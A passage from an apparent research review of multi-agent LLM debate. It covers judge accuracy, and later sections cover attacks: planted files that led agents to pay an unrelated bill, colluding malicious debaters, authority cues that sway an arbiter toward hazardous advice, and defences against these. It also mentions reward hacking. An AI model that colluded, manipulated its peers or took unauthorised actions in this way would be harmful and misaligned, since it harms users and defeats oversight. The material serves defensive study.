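The average changed little because larger changes on two tasks partly offset each other. Removing all three safeguards lowered the score from 89.0 to 84.1 on checking claims against evidence, though the quotation check accounted for only 0.7 points of the drop. Removing them raised the score from 79.7 to 82.8 on deciding whether questions could be answered. That task supplies little text to quote, so the required quotations and self-criticism may only have distracted the debaters.

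### What the game theory proves

Chen and colleagues also use game theory to argue that collaboration is better than competition. Their ideal judge starts from the debaters' first answers and reasoning, then updates its belief with each message. Suppose it thinks a response is 60% likely to contain an error, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A message that is three times as likely to appear if there is an error than if there isn't raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, or 82%. A message that is equally likely in both cases leaves the odds unchanged.

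Let R(X) be the lowest error rate the judge can reach from X alone, and let V be its error rate after a debate. The argument has three parts:

- **Competition:** A debater's payoff depends only on whether the judge picks its side, so it can make the same case whether or not that side is right. If both debaters do this, their messages say nothing about the truth, and V_competitive = R(X). Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. (In an equilibrium, neither debater can do better by changing its strategy alone.)
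- **Consensus:** The judge receives only what the debaters agree on. Leaving out their disagreements can't help an ideal judge, and it does harm if those disagreements would have corrected the verdict.
- **Collaboration:** A debater's payoff is the amount of information its messages add about the truth. The judge can always ignore the messages, so V_collaborative is at most R(X).

Chen and colleagues combine these into a ranking:

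V_collaborative ≤ V_consensus ≤ R(X) = V_competitive.

The ranking depends partly on which equilibrium they choose for each kind of debate. They score competitive debate at the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, and the other two kinds at the equilibrium that is best for the judge. At its worst equilibrium, consensus-seeking debate would be no better than competitive debate, because the debaters could immediately agree on an arbitrary answer and tell the judge nothing.

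Chen and colleagues suggest that competitive debate can also have an informative equilibrium. This is doubtful under their own assumptions if both debaters know the truth and can send any message. The game is then zero-sum, with the same moves and payoffs whether or not the response contains an error. For any given X, each side must therefore win equally often in both cases, so the verdict doesn't indicate whether there is an error. Competition can inform the judge if the truth limits what debaters can send. For example, a debater can't produce a verified quotation that isn't in the text.

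The result for collaboration assumes that debaters value information about the truth. The experiments prompt debaters to behave this way, but don't measure or reward the information in their messages. The proof that collaboration is at least as good as consensus also assumes that both kinds of debate produce the same messages before any filtering, although different instructions would probably lead to different messages.

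An informative message doesn't always make the judge more accurate, so Chen and colleagues' claim that collaborative debate is strictly better than no debate whenever its messages carry information is slightly too strong. Suppose the judge is 80% sure that there is an error, and a message will change this to 90% or 70% with equal probability. The judge will decide that there is an error in both cases, and will still be wrong 20% of the time on average.

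The theory also doesn't explain why competition did so much damage in the tests, since an ideal judge could ignore a misleading debate and do no worse than before. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real judges aren't ideal and can believe false arguments.

### When competition informs the judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that competition between debaters could help a judge a great deal. Two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story, which they could read but the judge could not. A program checked their quotations against the text, as in Chen and colleagues' design. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was right half the time, and the judge could ask it questions.

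| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The debaters used GPT-4-Turbo, and for each turn a program picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts. This selection made verdicts more accurate in debate because it helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. In consultancy, it made verdicts less accurate.

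Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could defend a wrong answer by making up a different story. The judge couldn't check it, and the debate could approach the babbling equilibrium. The researchers also kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited reading time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. The story therefore contained a clear answer for the debaters to point to, which many practical questions lack.

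To help a judge, debaters need to quote a text well, not just have access to it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) found that judges were right 84% of the time when two people debated and 74% when one person acted as consultant. When AI models took these roles, judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. Relative to the length of their arguments, the AI debaters quoted less than half as much of the story as the human debaters did, and 35% of what the AI debaters quoted repeated earlier quotations.

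Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant's side was chosen at random. Debate also beat a judge answering alone when only the debaters could read the source text, but results in that comparison were mixed on the other tasks. Chen and colleagues' error detection resembles those other tasks, since the judge can read the request and the response itself and has less to learn from the debaters.

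All these AI debaters followed prompts, but developers can also train models through competition. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and a judge decides. The paper found that, compared with ordinary training on feedback from an AI model, this reduces reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing the task properly.

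### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), led from the University of Buenos Aires, tested debate without giving the debaters a hidden text. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, they wrote 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, each with one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, using at most 100 words a turn. Each judge chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

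Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista reports this rise alongside the study's total of 507 participants, but it comes from only 92 of them. Two other groups also judged a debate alone before discussing it, so their answers can be added to make a larger sample:

| What people read | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
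| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three debate groups together | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The combined gain is 10 points instead of 16, but the evidence that people improved is stronger. After reading a debate, 58 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 25 switched the other way. A difference that large would be very unlikely if people were equally likely to switch in either direction.

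The evidence that debate is better than consultancy is weaker. People in the first debate group finished 8.9 points ahead of the consultancy group, but a gap of that size could easily be chance in groups of 92 and 80 people. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without making them more accurate.

### Why the people started below chance

The experiment's design may help explain why the first group started at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Carro and colleagues chose topics that most people know little about. They made each false statement plausible and gave it about the same length and detail as the true one. They also balanced each group so that roughly half of the participants held a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

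In the first debate group, only 20% of people with the false general belief initially chose the right statement, compared with 30% to 38% in the other groups, although people were selected in a similar way. The first group therefore seems to have started unusually low by chance, which left more room for improvement. Even random guessing on the second attempt would have brought its accuracy close to 50%. But random guessing doesn't explain the whole gain, since 19 people in this group switched to the right statement and only 4 switched to the wrong one.

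The questions also have a pattern that makes the results harder to generalise. In all ten topics, the true side holds that the technology or discovery exists or is making progress, and the false side denies it. One question is whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research and decided they weren't viable. The debater on the true side can mention Concorde, which entered passenger service in 1976. A reader who accepts that Concorde flew also has a strong clue to the other questions about supersonic aircraft.

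A judge that always chose the side claiming that the technology existed would do very well on this test, so the study can't show whether debate would help people reject a false claim that a technology already exists. The researchers wrote the true statements from sources they considered reliable, but no experts in the relevant fields checked them.

### AI models as judges

AI judges started with much higher scores on the same statements, which left them less room to improve. These are the results for models that had no instructions to adopt a particular belief:

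| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant, though accuracy also fell for the other two small open models. People gained more from debate on average, but on these questions every commercial model was more accurate before reading a debate than people were afterwards.

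Carro and colleagues also told AI judges to adopt a true or false general belief but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The researchers warn that the judges may have found these instructions contradictory. The results may therefore reflect how each model follows instructions more than how it weighs arguments.

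People don't always gain an advantage over AI judges when the two start with closer scores. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%. AI judges told to take on human personas reached 78.5% when the debaters knew those personas.

### Several judges

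Using several judges can help, but the method of combining their verdicts matters. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put their human judges into groups of three and took a majority vote in each. The vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. When people discussed the debate with one another, their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%.

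Discussion could also make AI judges worse. The accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to reach a consensus. In panels that could end in disagreement, judges who alone had the right answer gave in 25.8% of the time, while judges who alone had the wrong answer accepted the right one only 17.7% of the time. Debaters show the same kind of conformity, and among judges it can undo the benefit of keeping them separate from the debate.

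Panels of seven different judges improved from 58.3% to 64.3% after discussion. Carro and colleagues gave these judges different personas as well as different models, so the test doesn't show which kind of diversity helped. They didn't test a vote among diverse judges without discussion, which would have shown whether those panels needed the discussion.

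## Tests with faulty or malicious participants

In most of the experiments so far, every agent either tried to help its group or openly defended an answer. Security tests drop this assumption in several ways. A user may put a harmful request to honest agents, which should refuse it. An agent may be faulty without anyone wanting the group to fail. Or an attacker may control an agent to make the group get the answer wrong.

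### Harmful requests

In *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, Chern, Fan and Liu (2024) used 100 requests from a collection of attempts to get harmful replies from language models. They paired agents with different instructions and let them debate for two rounds. A classifier then gave each reply a toxicity score, the probability that the reply is offensive.

| Harmless or neutral agent | Its toxicity, before and after | Harmful agent | Its toxicity, before and after |
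|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.28, 0.36 | Llama 2 Chat, retrained on uncensored chats | 0.62, 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.20, 0.17 | text-curie-001, a weaker model | 0.78, 0.58 |
| text-davinci-003, no safety instructions | 0.20, 0.67 | text-davinci-003 | 0.67, 0.83 |

The harmful Llama agent also improved when it revised its reply alone, but only to 0.53, so its harmless peer probably accounts for about half the improvement. The harmless agent got worse, but the pair's average still fell from 0.45 to 0.39. That is well above the 0.28 the harmless agent scored before the debate. Debate therefore helps if nobody knows which agent is safe, but an operator who knows would do better to use that agent alone. In the last pair, the harmful agent made its neutral peer much more toxic and became more toxic itself.

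The score measures offensive wording rather than harm. In one printed exchange, an agent offers to help with a crime and then reads a peer's refusal. Its revised reply adds a warning about fines and jail but still offers help. A classifier may rate this reply as less toxic than the first.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, looked at safety decisions based on conflicting documents. In each of 100 cases, some documents gave safe guidance and others gave hazardous advice. Agents debated what to do, and an arbiter (another language model) read the documents and the debate and then decided. The documents stayed the same, but the number of agents arguing for the hazardous advice, their job titles and their tone varied. These are the shares of cases in which the arbiter adopted the hazardous advice, using DeepSeek's chat model:

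| Debate | Three agents | Five agents | Five agents, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent argues for the unsafe option | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Both sides equally confident | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| An unsafe agent has a senior title | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Unsafe side sounds certain, safe side hedges | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Most agents argue for the unsafe option | 68% | 100% | 2% |

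The same model working alone never adopted the hazardous advice. Three other models showed the same weakness in five-agent debates, with worst results of 87% to 100%.

Mao and colleagues told each agent which side to argue for and told the others to defer to the agent with the senior title, so the 86% partly measures how well agents follow instructions. The neutral debate is also an uneven baseline, because it had one unsafe agent among five, while the debate with the senior agent had two. The debate in which both sides were equally confident also had two unsafe agents, and the arbiter adopted the hazardous advice in 6% of cases. Even against this baseline, the title and the instruction to defer added 80 percentage points.

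A separate test with an unsafe majority did not show that longer debates help. Unsafe decisions fell from 91% after one round to 23% after three, but 76% of the arbiter's decisions after three rounds were unreadable, and 23 of the 24 readable ones were unsafe.

In the defence, the arbiter first decides from the documents alone. A program then removes names, titles and expressions of certainty from the debate before the arbiter reads it. The arbiter may change its decision only if the debate turns up new evidence. Most of the protection comes from the early decision. In a test that left out parts of the defence, hazardous advice got through in at most 5% of cases with the full defence, 16% without the early decision and 4% without the removal of names and titles.

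This defence was almost bound to do well here, because the models already made safe decisions alone and the defence holds the arbiter to such a decision. The test has no cases in which debate corrects a mistake a model makes alone, so it can't show whether the defence preserves any benefit of debating.

### Faulty agents and lost messages

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, introduced subtle errors into the work of one agent at a time. They tested six existing systems, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and compared three ways of organising a group:

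- In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. Performance fell by 23.7%.
- In a flat group, agents talk to one another as equals. Performance fell by 10.5%.
- In a hierarchy, one agent oversees others that talk among themselves. Performance fell by 5.5%. One of the two hierarchical systems was a debate between two agents in front of a judge.

Huang and colleagues credit the hierarchy's result to the top agent, which sees several answers to the same task. Seeing several answers may matter more than having one agent in charge. In the chains, the faulty agent wrote the code, so the later agents had no second version to compare it with. In the debate, the judge also had input from a debater that was working properly.

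Errors reduced performance most in programming, by 22.6%, and least in translation, by 4.7%. Without added errors, the groups outscored single agents by about five points on average. A faulty agent could erase that advantage or make the group score lower than a single agent.

Some groups did better with the errors than without them. The largest gain was 12.1%, for the debate system using GPT-3.5 on a test that involved comparing chatbot replies. That test has only 80 items, so the gain may be due to chance.

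Huang and colleagues also tested two defenses. They told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and they added an agent that inspected and corrected messages. Together, the defenses recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost in the two systems that faulty agents hurt most.

Even when an agent works correctly, its messages can arrive damaged or not at all. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied such faults in more than 29,000 runs of agent workflows, in which agents request actions, collect results and pass evidence to a final checker. Under these faults, flat groups completed 53.0% of tasks, chains 3.3% and hierarchies 3.2%, a very different ranking from the one Huang and colleagues found.

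Almost all of the flat groups' advantage came from tests in which the message carrying evidence to the final checker never arrived. In those tests, their success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than that of the other groups. When the fault occurred earlier, the difference was less than one point. Zhou and colleagues explain that the checker in a flat group could often get the evidence by another route.

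The two studies' rankings differ, but in both, a group did well if the agent making the final decision had a second source for the information it needed. Debaters usually provide one because each works on the whole question. They don't if they all rely on the same bad document.

Missing text can also be hard to notice. Across all types of fault, 20.7% of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign of a problem. When only part of a message was missing, the figure was 76.2%. Shortening messages to save tokens in a debate may carry a similar risk.

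### One adversary among three agents

*MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of deliberate sabotage. Three agents answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law, then debated and voted. One argued for a wrong answer throughout. It couldn't change the other agents' instructions or messages, but it had a vote. It generally lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to almost 40 percentage points, and adding agents or rounds made little difference.

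An adversary can lower a group's accuracy without persuading anyone. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each honest agent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote among three honest agents is right 89.6% of the time. If one of the three instead always votes for the wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64% of the time. Accuracy therefore drops by 25.6 percentage points even if the agents exchange no messages.

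Amayuelas and colleagues measured persuasion by comparing the votes in the first and last rounds, since the adversary votes in both. With GPT-3.5, accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points over the debate on all four tests, and agreement with the adversary rose by 28 to 40 points. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the 2024 study, was hard to persuade. Its accuracy fell by about six points on two tests and rose by three and nine points on the other two, and its agreement with the adversary fell on all four.

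### When debate absorbs an attack

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MADBench*, tested a wider range of attackers against groups of five agents, running on GPT-4o unless stated otherwise. An extra agent, the orchestrator, gives out the task, reads the final responses and decides on the answer. Only the orchestrator is allowed to change files, send emails or make payments. The benchmark sorts attackers by what they control:

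- **Resources:** the attacker can alter documents, emails or tool descriptions that the agents use, but not the agents themselves.
- **Agents:** the attacker controls one or more debaters, but not the orchestrator.
- **Orchestrator:** the attacker controls the agent that assigns the task and makes the final decision.

For attacks on accuracy, the success rate covers only tasks that the group got right without an attack. If the group got 50 tasks right and the attack turns 10 of those answers wrong, the rate is 20%. Liu and colleagues divide the rate in debate by the rate for a single agent to get what they call the amplification factor. The attack succeeds less often in debate than against a single agent if the factor is below 1, and more often if it is above 1.

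The table shows some of the results, with single-agent rates worked out from the published factors:

| What the attacker alters | What counts as success | Debate | One agent | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents available to three of the five agents | Wrong answer | 60% | 82% | 0.74 |
| Description of a tool that every agent can use | Wrong answer | 49% | 56% | 0.87 |
| A file or email that every agent can read | Wrong result on an office task | 100% | 95% | 1.05 |
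| A file or email that every agent can read | Any unauthorised action, when the attacker asks for a forbidden file | 96% | 50% | 1.93 |

The first row makes debate look better than it is. Only three of the five debaters had access to the altered documents, whereas the single agent always did. If one randomly chosen debater answered alone, the attack would succeed about 49% of the time (60% of 82%), less often than in the debate. The second row is a fairer comparison because every agent had access to the altered tool. In that row, debate and a single agent seem to differ by about four questions.

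The result in the last row may be due more to the number of agents than to debate. A run counts as a failure if any honest agent takes an unauthorised action. If each of five agents independently did so half the time, 97% of runs would fail, close to the 96% observed. Five agents that never exchanged messages might therefore have failed as often.

In one printed case, though, the debate caused the harm. The user wanted a change of address. An altered file led the agents to open an unrelated bill that contained a request for payment. Two of the five agents at first recommended paying it. After one round of debate, all five recommended it, and the orchestrator sent 98.70 to the account on the bill. An agent working alone read the same two files and changed only the address.

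MADBench also includes 100 harmful requests. The attack drew a harmful answer from the debaters 2.4% of the time, with a factor of 0.88. That is only about two successes, so the result is weak evidence about whether debate makes agents refuse more often.

### Colluding agents and stronger models

When the attacker controls debaters, coordination makes a difference. These are the attack success rates on factual questions:

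| Malicious agents among five | All argue for the same wrong answer | Each chooses its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| Two | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| Three | 28.3% | 11.3% |

With three colluding agents, a majority vote would always give the wrong answer. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer in only 28.3% of cases because it read the agents' evidence instead of counting their answers. Having an agent weigh the evidence is therefore a defence, but it makes the group depend heavily on that agent. When the attacker controlled the orchestrator, the attack always succeeded because the orchestrator could ignore the debate.

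At most 3.3% of the honest agents that began with a right answer switched to a wrong one, so the attack worked mainly by influencing the final decision. This figure may leave out agents that went from a right answer to an undecided one, because it isn't clear whether Liu and colleagues count that as a switch. In one printed debate about the highest-grossing film, both honest agents started with the right answer, *Avatar*, but changed their answers to "inconclusive" and "ambiguous". The orchestrator then sided with the three colluding agents.

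They also repeated the attack by three colluding agents with newer models:

| Model | Wrong answers caused by the attack | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.3% | 7% |

The percentages in the middle column fit 15 wrong answers out of 53, 4 out of 58 and 2 out of 61. The drop in wrong answers from GPT-4o to GPT-5 probably isn't due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra could be. The orchestrator and the debaters changed models together, so the test can't show whether better debating or a better final decision caused the improvement.

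There is little evidence on different debate procedures, because the benchmark uses essentially one. With GPT-4o, the success rate was 28.3% after one round, 26.9% after two and 33.3% after three, with no clear trend. Liu and colleagues don't compare communication networks or test any added defences.

### Filtering messages

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, compared four defences against a single malicious agent. Three honest agents, all running Qwen3.5-9B, debated with it for three rounds on 400 MMLU-Pro questions. The attacker could send messages and state an answer like any other agent, but accuracy was calculated only from the honest agents' answers, so the whole drop in accuracy comes from the attacker's influence on them.

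| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% | |
| Filter based on confidence | 67.9% | 32.3% | 16% |
| Filter based on the content of messages | 68.3% | 36.8% | 26% |
| Filter adapted from numerical consensus | 68.4% | 46.1% | 48% |
| Training against the attack | 71.3% | 68.8% | nearly all |

The filters did little harm when there was no attacker, but none recovered even half of the accuracy lost when there was one. Ju and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't enough against an agent whose messages are well-formed and persuasive.

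The content-based filter, Self-Anchored Consensus, comes from *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026). A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, including telling different peers different things. Each agent drops the messages it judges unreliable, then refines its own answer. Lee and colleagues report that this suppresses malicious agents in tests of mathematics and common sense, while earlier methods do much worse under attack. The weaker result in the newer test suggests that the filter's success depends on how convincing the attacker is.

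### Limiting links and mixing models

Fewer links between agents can keep a malicious agent's messages from reaching some of its peers. For example, AgentPrune learns which links to cut, and its cuts prevented most of the damage when the malicious agents had also misbehaved while it was learning. But cutting links also removes sources an agent could use to check a claim.

Lee and colleagues give a condition for how well connected the network must be. If up to F agents are malicious, the network must be (F + 1)-robust, so one malicious agent requires a 2-robust network. In the standard definition, a network is r-robust if, for any two groups of agents that share no members, at least one group has an agent that hears from at least r agents outside its own group.

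The ring, which saves many tokens in ordinary debates, does not meet this condition. In a ring of six agents split into two neighbouring groups of three, the agents at the ends of each group hear one outsider each, and the agent in the middle hears none. In a fully connected network of six, every agent in these groups hears three outsiders, and the condition also holds for any other choice of groups. A designer who expects malicious agents may therefore have to keep links that look wasteful when every agent is honest.

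There is much less evidence that mixing models protects a group. In tests by Chern and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo made its weaker partner less toxic, but the partner still scored 0.58 for toxicity after the debate. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.17 both in that debate and when it revised its replies alone, so adding the weaker model brought no clear benefit. A better test would compare a mixed group with a group using only its strongest model, under the same attack.

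### Training agents to resist persuasion

Training gave the best result in the comparison by Ju and colleagues. They collected debates between honest agents and the attacker and sampled several replies from the honest agents. They then trained the model to prefer replies that kept the answer the agent had given in the same debate without an attacker. The trained agents also did better against an attack from earlier work, scoring 68.1% compared with 42.8% for untrained agents.

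The training rewards agents for consistency even when their answers are wrong, so an agent that was wrong in the debate without an attacker learns to stay wrong when the attacker is present. This could also make agents slower to accept valid corrections from honest peers. Accuracy without an attack rose slightly, from 68.9% to 71.3%, but that score doesn't measure whether agents still accept good corrections as often as before.

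The recovery may also depend on the attacker not adapting to the defences. Ju and colleagues trained the agents using an earlier version of the attacker and tested them against the final version, but didn't retrain the attacker to beat any of the defences. Someone who could study the trained agents might find arguments that still work on them.
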